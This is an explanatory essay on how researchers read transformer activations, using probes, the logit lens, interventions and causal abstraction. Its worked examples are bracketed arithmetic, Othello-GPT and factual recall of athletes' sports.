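# Whether transformers explicitly represent knowledge and reasoning steps, and how noisy those representations are

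## What transformer activations are and how they are read

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and then predicts the next piece of text. The lists it computes along the way are called its activations. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record them all, but working out what the numbers represent takes further analysis.

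A capable model continues "(3 + 4) * 2 =" with 14. If the model represents the intermediate value 7, it must do so in its activations, because 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses this example in his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He argues that the natural way to do the sum includes a step whose value is 7, and that whatever one part of the network passes to the next has to go through a single vector, so this vector should contain the 7. Testing this prediction requires tools for reading the activations.

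### One forward pass

A fixed procedure first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a set vocabulary. Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the process using the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. The layers run in order, and each one reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in.

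A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions: for each token it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and copies in a weighted mix of what their vectors contain. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, works on each position by itself. Write h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for what the two blocks add there. Then

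h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. After the last layer one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits, and the next token comes from among the high scorers. One run from input text to logits is a forward pass. An activation, in the strict sense, is the vector at one layer and one token position during such a run.

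The activations for the sum could therefore represent 7 well before the equals sign. Attention at each position can only use that position and earlier ones, but at the closing bracket these already include the 3, the plus sign and the 4, which is all the model needs. Later positions could then read the result from the closing bracket through attention.

The residual stream is also a bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. Everything the first half passes to the second has to fit through the stream. That makes it the sensible place to look for a 7, but it is also why Elhage and colleagues expect the stream to be unusually hard to interpret.

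### Silent steps and written steps

A forward pass produces one token. To generate more text, the system appends that token to the input and runs the network again. Many models use this process to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the written working is called chain of thought. A model that writes "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 * 2 = 14" includes the intermediate result, 7, in its text. If a model instead writes 14 immediately after "(3 + 4) * 2 =", researchers have to examine its activations to find out whether it computed the 7.

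Within a pass, information moves up through the layers and from left to right across the text, never back down. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token, so the longest chain of operations between one token and the next limits how much sequential work a model can do without writing anything. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use the length of this chain as their measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count elementary operations, such as one multiplication or the addition of two numbers, and arrive at upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest model they analyse in Google's Gemma 3 family and 11,662 for the largest. These bounds don't amount to a great deal of reasoning, because a single layer uses many such operations just to combine its inputs.

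The limit on how much serial computation a standard transformer can do without writing a token rises with its number of layers. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that this limit has grown slowly across models with public weights. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would change if developers moved to designs that feed a whole vector, instead of a token, back into the network. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate that a token carries about 15 bits and a vector of 2,560 numbers carries about 41,000.

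Two steps of arithmetic sit far below any of these ceilings. The architecture leaves room for a 7 without guaranteeing one.

### Properties as directions

Researchers usually assume that a property corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the strength of the property is how far the activation extends along that direction. If the residual stream holds a 7, then, no single entry in the list has to represent it. The individual entries have no special standing, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before.

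In a two-dimensional example, the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) might represent "this text is in French". The reading is the dot product of u and the activation, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The activation (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the activation (1, −2) gives 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. With a cut-off at zero, only the first counts as French.

The same space can hold another property along w = (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to u. Adding 3u to the second activation gives (2.8, 0.4), which raises its French reading from −1 to 2 and leaves its reading along w at 2. If the other property had used the direction (1, 0) instead, its reading would have risen from 1 to 2.8, though nothing about that property had changed. Models probably store more properties than they have dimensions (superposition), so we should expect some leakage of this kind in practice.

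The idea that models represent features as directions is older than transformers. In word vectors from 2013, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed offset between words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies of this type, but under 30% on a larger benchmark. The survey also distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. There are counterexamples to the strong form. Days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit additions lie along a spiral in several models, including Llama 3 8B. The spiral makes it harder to look for a number such as 7 in a model's activations, because 7 may be a point on the curve, close to 6 and 8,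 with no direction of its own.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but says that straight lines approximate many features well over a useful range. On this evidence, the assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it needs to be checked for each property and each model.

### Three basic tools

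A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many texts with known labels, saves the activations h from one layer, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

comes as close as possible to the labels, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Without the σ, the same formula predicts a quantity, such as the value of 3 + 4. The test then uses texts that played no part in the fitting. A good deal depends on asking for the right variable. Lee and colleagues recall a transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello: probes for "black or white" on each square reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%. And a probe that separates two classes hasn't necessarily found a direction one can push along to turn one into the other, as *Do vision models know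 that three is three?* (2026) points out.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix U, which the model normally uses only after its last layer, to the activation at an earlier layer.

scores(ℓ) = U h(ℓ)

The result is a ranked list of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. If "7" ranks first at a middle layer and "14" at the last, the model may have computed 7 as a step toward 14. But the method assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this assumption the method's critical weakness. The lens becomes less reliable in earlier layers, and a refinement called the Jacobian lens corrects for the change of format. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer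 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as the top token.

A causal intervention changes an activation during the forward pass to test whether the output changes as predicted. A researcher can copy in an activation from a run on another text (activation patching), add a direction v to the activation h to get h + αv, where α sets the strength (steering), or remove the component of h along v by subtracting (h · v)v, when v has length one (ablation). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* combines the last two into a swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. For the sum, a researcher would swap "7" for "8" partway through the forward pass and check whether the output becomes 16. Copying in a whole activation from "(3 + 5) * 2 =" would be a weaker test, because it might bring along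 the 5 or the finished 16 together with the 8. Even a swap can mislead if it puts the model in a state that no real text would produce.

### The tools on a bracketed sum

In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate values in the activations of one small model, Llama 3.2-3B, as it did arithmetic. They wrote 8,547 expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operations, with and without brackets, and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly. Using the logit lens, they found that the result of the first operation was the top token at some point between layers 16 and 27 in 2,799 of these expressions (63.6%). It always became the top token just after a feed-forward block, which suggests that these blocks do the calculating while attention gathers the numbers.

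In most cases, then, the activations contain an intermediate value like the 7. In the other 36%, the model got the right answer but the lens never ranked the intermediate value first, either because the model computed the answer another way or because it represented the value in a form the lens doesn't detect.

The probes fit the intermediate value well from just after the first layer onwards. These results look stronger, but there is reason to discount them because the probes may be doing some of the arithmetic themselves. A sum is a linear function of the numbers in it, so a probe that detects the 3 and the 4 in the activation can add them. Products have nearly the same problem, since the best linear formula accounts for about 88% of the variation in the product over all pairs of digits from 1 to 9.

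Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also intervened on the model. Deleting the output of the first layer's attention block made 95.7% of the answers wrong, but this is hard to interpret because that block may well process the digits themselves. In a finer intervention, they swapped selected entries between the activations at the plus sign and the multiplication sign in expressions such as "3 + 4 * 5 =", to see whether the answer would change from 23 to 35, the result of working from left to right. The swap changed the model's top answer in several instances, which is evidence about how the model encodes the order of operations. Neither intervention targeted the intermediate value, so they don't show whether the 14 depends on the 7.

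### What a right answer leaves open

Researchers need to read activations because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A model that answers a short sum with 14 could have memorized the answer, since short sums are common in its training text and it can store a few thousand of them. It could also have used a shortcut, a regularity that happens to give the right answer without the intermediate steps.

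The same concern applies to factual questions, which a model may answer correctly through a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of a sentence that stops just before naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could work out that the year was 1984 and then recall where the Games were held. It could also answer "United States" because the actress and the country often appear together, or because the United States is a common answer to such questions. Yang and colleagues therefore drop every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text. This helps, but it requires searching a training corpus, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) notes that filtering documents at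 that scale is hard. It argues that memorised answers can explain much, but not all, of models' success on such questions when they don't write out their reasoning, and it draws no strong conclusion about how much.

When a model correctly answers unfamiliar questions, it is less likely to have memorized the answers, but this doesn't show which steps it took. For example, it could calculate (3 + 4) × 2 by doubling 3 and 4 separately, then adding 6 and 8. It would have used intermediate steps even though no activation represented 7.

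## Information that is present, information that is used, and explicit representation

A researcher who reports a 7 in the activations for "(3 + 4) * 2 =" could be making any of four claims. From weakest to strongest:

1. The value is decodable. Some probe, however complicated, recovers it from an activation.
2. A simple read-out recovers it across contexts. One linear probe, fitted once, still gives the bracket's value with new numbers, or with a different operation after the bracket.
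3. Later layers use it. If the researcher changes the encoding of the value, the answer changes.
4. Later layers use it as the value of the bracket. Changing the 7 to an 8 gives 16 when the text goes on with "* 2", 40 when it goes on with "* 5", and 7 when it goes on with "− 1".

Information that is used is easy to mistake for explicit representation, because an edit can change the answer without changing the value of the bracket. Suppose an edit adds 2 to whatever number the model is about to write. After "* 2" it turns 14 into 16, as changing the bracket from 7 to 8 would. After "* 5" it turns 35 into 37, but changing the bracket would give 40.

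Below, "explicit" means that the second and third claims both hold: a simple, fixed read-out recovers the information across contexts, and later parts of the model use it. Saying that the model first adds 3 and 4 and then doubles the result also requires the fourth claim to hold.

Information can be present in a model's activations without being used. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer that does chains of arithmetic modulo 50 and produces six vectors instead of writing out its steps. In two-step problems, they could read the intermediate value at all six positions, where the logit lens gave it an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. They then corrupted an input that the value depends on and patched in activations from a correct run, one position at a time. Patching just before the six vectors could restore every answer.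 Patching the first vector restored about 80% and the second about 70%, but patching any of the last four restored none, although the value was still readable there.

This doesn't quite prove that the last four are unused. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from reading all but one of these positions, the third or fourth vector alone recovered most of the accuracy. The later copies may be backups that matter only when the answer position can't read the earlier ones.

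Kantamneni, Kim and colleagues, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Math?*, found a similar gap in 25 small transformers. Each model saw pairs of numbers related by y = wx and had to predict the next y, so the natural intermediate value is the slope w. An edit meant to set the slope to 0.5 worked fully in four models, partly in five, and failed in 16. In one of the partial successes, the model encoded something close to w², and after the edit it behaved as if the slope were sometimes 0.5 and sometimes −0.5, which have the same square. The edit had therefore changed something the model uses, but that quantity was close to w² rather than w itself.

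### Why decoding proves little

Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that researchers have taken a probe's success to show several things, including that the representations are good and that the information is easy to extract. But a probe may succeed merely because the activations carry much of the input, since anything computable from the input is also computable from a faithful copy of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations. A probe powerful enough to do arithmetic could therefore compute the 7 itself from the activations of a model that can't add.

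*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure part of this problem. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but gives each distinct word a fixed random label. Nothing in the model's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have identified each word and memorized its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

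In a made-up example, a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a town is in Europe. She takes 5,000 towns, half of them European, with ten sentences about each. She trains each probe on eight sentences per town and tests it on the other two. For the control task, she tosses a coin for each town and labels all ten of its sentences with the result. A linear probe scores 95% on Europe and 60% on the coin tosses, for a selectivity of 35 points. A probe with a large hidden layer scores 97% and 94%, for a selectivity of 3 points. The second probe is more accurate, but she learns less about the model from it because it could have memorized which towns are European.

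The real results looked much like this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and cost almost no accuracy.

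A second check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's learned word vectors but gave the recurrent layers above them random weights. A linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on the first trained layer and 96.6% on the second. The second trained layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 rather than 20.6, so the probe there depended less on recognizing individual words.

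The third check trains the probe on the input text alone, without the network. A linear probe can add the digits in a bracketed sum itself, but it can't fit random labels for every pair of digits, so it would look selective even if the network hadn't computed the sum. Only training a probe on the raw digits would show that the sum can be recovered without the network.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a related objection: the best possible model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task doesn't look much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels isolate what the probe learns by itself. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real task, though other tests had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. Voita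 and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a different measure, the number of bits it takes to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe scores worse on this measure if it needs a lot of data or has to be complex.

The better control tasks target the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will recover a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes outscored this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama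 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

All of these checks test whether the information is present and how easily one can extract it. Finding out whether the model uses it requires interventions.

### Swapping a value between two runs

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher copies part of an activation from the model's run on one text, the source, into its run on another, the base, then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares the results.

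Suppose the base text is "(3 + 4) * 2 =", whose answer is 14, and the source text is "(1 + 5) * 3 =", whose answer is 18. The proposed algorithm computes the bracket first, then multiplies. If we move its bracket value from source to base, it computes 6 × 2 = 12. If the corresponding swap in the model also produces 12, the model has combined the source's bracket value with the base's multiplier, as the algorithm does. It can't simply have received the finished answer from the source run, because that answer is 18.

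Causal abstraction turns this into a general definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an edit to the network. The map ω gives the matching edit to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation requires that editing the network and then translating its state gives the same values as making the matching edit in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't determine where in the network a variable sits. Locating a variable also requires assigning each variable its own part of the network, with no overlaps.

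A variable is rarely stored in a set of individual units, so the standard method, distributed alignment search, looks for a rotation of the activation space that puts the variable into a few coordinates. It rotates the activations from two texts, swaps those coordinates, rotates back, and runs the rest of the model. Training adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new text pairs on which they match.

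Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes four objects as input and determines whether the first two have the same relation as the last two (both pairs match, or neither does). The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. No grouping of individual units matched that algorithm, but a rotation of one layer did. This is good evidence for our fourth claim, because each swap tests the result for one pair in combination with different results for the other.

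### Edits that work through the wrong pathway

Even a successful swap can produce what Makelov and colleagues (2023) called an interpretability illusion, in which the edit seems to change a variable the model uses but actually works through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

Suppose activations have two entries and, on ordinary text, are always (−1, 0) or (1, 0). The first entry tracks some property of the text, but the computation in later layers depends only on the second. A researcher takes (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and replaces the base's component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the source's. The components are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the swap adds √2 times the diagonal, which is (1, 1), and the edited activation is (0, 1). The output changes because the second entry is no longer 0. The researcher would conclude that the model uses the property, though the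 property never affects the output on ordinary text.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a reply by Wu and colleagues that a direction a model really uses can lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so an edit isn't suspect merely because part of it lies there. If ordinary activations in the example were instead (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the diagonal would be the model's real encoding, even though later layers read only one of its two entries. So we have to check whether the part of the direction that drives the output also varies with the property on ordinary text.

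*Parasite Features* also shows that the problem can arise without a dormant pathway, because an edit can connect any direction that distinguishes between inputs to any direction that changes the output. In a deliberately absurd test on the small model Pythia-1B, a learned linear map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a model competent in English has no reason to follow one.

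Nobody would believe that finding, so it does little harm, but a second case in the same paper is more worrying because it concerns a step that people expect to find. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and the schoolbook method adds the units first and carries a one when they exceed 9. To test for the carry, one can take "27 and 64", which has a carry, and swap in the no-carry value from "18 and 11", which should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Plain rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates did much better.

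Two further checks count against the conclusion that the map had found the carry. First, Sutter and colleagues moved activations around the map's two-dimensional plane. One direction separated inputs with a carry from those without, but the perpendicular direction shifted the answer up or down by ten. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each input already sat in the region that produces its own output. Second, when they deleted the whole plane, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they deleted random planes. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this doesn't prove that the plane is unused, but if it held the model's only record of the carry, many more sums should have gone wrong.

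### Maps that can match almost anything

The carry result came from a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Sutter and colleagues had proved in 2025 that if the map can be any reversible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with perfect agreement under interchange interventions. The theorem assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, that each layer has some activation that leads to each output, and that the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order.

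The result holds because every input produces a distinct activation and every output can be produced by some activation. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore identify the input exactly and send the edited state to an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map works like a lookup table, so the match between the network's output and the algorithm's prediction is no evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

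The experiments go further than the theorem by including language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The task is to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With flexible non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on the models with random weights.

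The maps had low accuracy when the training and test texts had no names in common, as we would expect if they were tables of answers. This failure had not shown up on an ordinary test set, which had familiar names in new combinations.

Allowing only linear maps also helps. On the largest model in that experiment, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only after full training, and they improved roughly as the model did. Their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own, however, so the maps contributed some of it themselves. Linear maps will also miss any variable that the model encodes non-linearly. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some variables need more than one dimension.

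Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They say the network does implement all of those algorithms in a thin sense, because the map gives someone control over the network, but most of the matches lack explanatory value. We want an algorithm that predicts what the network will do with new inputs, and it can only do that if the network itself processes those inputs using the same variable. For example, a network that compares shapes using a "same" variable should also use that variable to compare arrows, without anyone refitting the map.

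 This is a reasonable standard, but it makes a high interchange score on familiar inputs worth much less than it first appears.

### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is a good test of these distinctions because its training data contained lists of Othello moves but no boards or rules. Players take turns placing black and white discs, and a legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. A model that predicts legal moves might therefore keep track of the board.

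Li and colleagues (2022) trained probes to predict whether each square of the board was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, and probes with a hidden layer did far better. They then edited the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, and the model's predictions largely switched to moves that were legal on the edited board. These results suggested that the model uses a representation of the board but encodes it non-linearly.

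Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes now worked. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports that accuracy rose from 62–75% to 99%. Pushing an activation along the directions these probes found also changed the predicted moves in the expected way.

The labels matter because a linear probe cannot compute a disc's colour from whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine (it belongs to the player to move) and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe with access to m and t computes am + bt + c, which must be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to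 2c, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So 2c would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. Real accuracy can still exceed half, partly because an empty square is empty under either labelling. A hidden layer can multiply m by t, so the non-linear probe may have computed the colour itself.

The successful edits couldn't have shown whether the model represents discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours", because at any one move, changing a disc's colour also changes whose it is. Distinguishing the two requires comparing black's turns with white's, where the same push along the "mine" direction makes a disc black on black's turns and white on white's.

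On this evidence, ownership is explicit in Othello-GPT, because a simple read-out recovers it throughout the game and later layers use it. Colour is decodable, but the evidence doesn't show that it is explicit. Ownership is also the more natural variable for the task, because describing the board as mine and yours makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players. A linear probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable. How the model updates the board after each move is a separate question, which bears on whether it really computes the game.

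### What philosophers ask of a representation

An old idea in philosophy is that to represent something is to carry information about it, as a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses this idea to explain why probes matter, with Othello-GPT as its example. It also notes that the idea makes error hard to explain. Representations are supposed to be capable of error, but on Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true.

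Geiger and colleagues summarize Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation. An activation pattern represents a property, for a given task, if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to do the task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. The use criterion is close to our fourth claim. It requires the system to use the information about this property in particular, so a change in the output is not enough to meet it. None of the criteria requires a simple read-out, so a pattern could count as a representation in Harding's sense without being explicit.

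There is good evidence that Othello-GPT explicitly represents which player holds each square. Probes show that its activations carry this information, and editing the activations provides good evidence that the model uses it to predict moves. The edits also show that the model can misrepresent the board. After one of them, the activation encodes "mine" for a square that the opponent holds, and the model favours moves that would be legal only if that were true. A sceptic could object that the researcher introduced this error. Stronger evidence would be illegal moves that the model makes without any edits, along with proof that it had misrepresented the board in just the way that would explain them.

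Even then, someone could deny that there was an error. If the model always misreads one rare arrangement of discs, we could say that it misrepresents a square, or that it correctly represents a slightly odd property, "mine, except in that arrangement". Geiger and colleagues note that the odd property fits the network's behaviour better. To call this an error, we have to prefer the simpler description, perhaps because it predicts more or because the system tends to correct itself towards it. That preference is easy to defend for Othello, since the rules are about ownership and have no such exception.

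*Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes dropping the misrepresentation criterion because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because this makes each attribution of a representation less general. This objection matters little for Othello-GPT, which has only one task. But a language model may use the same fact to answer a question, translate a sentence and write a story. Under Harding's criteria, an edit that changes the answer to the question is not yet evidence about the other two tasks.

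## Facts about people, places and things

Most language models will continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The text doesn't contain that answer, so it has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training. To explain how the model recalls the fact, researchers need to find where it first enters the activations and which later parts of the model use it. They usually split a fact into a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (the sport he plays) and an attribute (basketball).

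### One recall, step by step

In the *Fact Finding* posts (2023), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind traced this recall through Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This test somewhat overstates the model's knowledge, because with only three sports to choose from, some athletes it knows nothing about will pass by a lucky guess.

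The model first has to combine "Michael" and "Jordan", which are separate tokens, because neither identifies the man on its own. In the first two layers, attention heads (the units of an attention block, each with its own weights for which positions to read from and what to copy) copy information about the first name to the position of "Jordan". For two-token names, the result is close to the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.

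The feed-forward blocks in the next five layers turn this sum into a description of the person. After these layers, a linear read-out at the "Jordan" position gives the right sport about 90% of the time. The layers hardly need attention, since removing its contribution from the third layer onwards lowered accuracy only slightly.

The model looks up the sport before it reaches the question, and does so even if no question follows. The words "plays the sport of" come after the name, so they can't affect the activation at "Jordan". The prompts began with a worked example about golf, which might have hinted that sport would matter, so the team also ran the model on names alone. The read-out still worked almost as well.

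At the end of the prompt, several attention heads attend to the name and copy the sport from it. One head in the middle layers does much of this copying. The team combined that head's weights with the unembedding to get a classifier for the three sports, without any training, and used it in place of everything the model does with the name from that layer on. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. This is better evidence than a trained probe could give, because the classifier is made from the model's own weights. The sport meets both conditions for an explicit representation, at least for these athletes.

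Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had found the same stages across many relations. They tested GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 questions it answered correctly, and stopped the last position from attending to chosen words at chosen layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words at earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. The last position therefore takes in information about the relation before information about the subject.

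Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject position and measured what share of the top 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share climbed through the layers to nearly half. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so some of the tokens are only loosely associated with the subject. Switching off early feed-forward blocks lowered the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention blocks.

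The wanted attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average when the lens was applied to the subject, just before an attention block moved the attribute to the last position. After the transfer it ranked first, so attention must be selecting the attribute as well as moving it. These transfers often happen in late layers, which may matter for questions that chain two facts, since few layers remain for a second lookup.

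This account is incomplete. Geva and colleagues detected an attention block supplying the final answer in 68.2% of the GPT-2 questions. In the rest, the attribute arrived some other way or in a form the lens doesn't detect. In 30.2% of the transfers they detected, the weights of some attention head already linked the subject to the attribute, so feed-forward blocks aren't the only store of facts. The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward blocks in GPT-type models, but finds that models based on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight family, rely more on attention.

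### What happens inside the lookup

The least understood part is how the feed-forward blocks get from a name to a sport. They need something that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, a logical AND, because adding up separate evidence from each name can't work. Suppose the model scored basketball as f(first name) + g(surname) and output "basketball" when the score passed some threshold. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both must pass. But the scores of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" have the same sum as theirs, so at least one of those names must also pass, even if that person played another sport.

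After several tests, Google DeepMind rejected the idea that a single neuron computes such an AND and outputs everything the model has stored about the person. In one test, the team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Jordan. If the same neurons supplied every fact, removing one should have damaged all nine together, but the effects on different facts were almost unrelated.

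Another test measured how far a neuron's activation departs from a sum. With E for the average activation, the measure is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither)

which is 0 for a sum and 1 for a perfect AND that switches between 0 and 1. Among neurons that feed the main extraction head, the neuron's own non-linear step typically accounted for only about 23% of the total. The rest came from earlier layers. The lookup must therefore have intermediate stages, though nobody knows what they stand for.

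The accuracy of a probe for the athlete's sport rose fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger jump in the layer that contains a neuron for baseball. This counts against a pure form of the team's second idea, which was that the early layers scramble each name into a vector unlike any other name's, as a hash function does, and later layers look up the result. If the scrambling were pure, the probe would do no better than chance until the lookup began. The baseball neuron responds more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete in about 89% of pairs, but it also responds to the word "External" in "External links". Removing it makes the model noticeably worse on baseball players.

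The team says it mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. There may be little to find, since no rule connects a person's name to their sport and the model has to memorize each case. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still describes the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear, and instead builds feed-forward blocks that store chosen facts. A model can represent the result of a lookup explicitly even if a person would recognize none of the steps that produce it.

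### Tracing a fact and editing it

A widely used method for finding where a fact passes through a model is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It takes three runs. The first is a normal run on a text such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the model should answer "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the activations. In the second run, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" makes the model lose the answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one activation from the first. The effect of that activation is

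P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Averaged across 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. These results agree with the stages above, in which feed-forward blocks write the facts into the name position. But the restored activation contains everything the model has recalled about the Space Needle by that point, so this method can't show how the model encodes the city.

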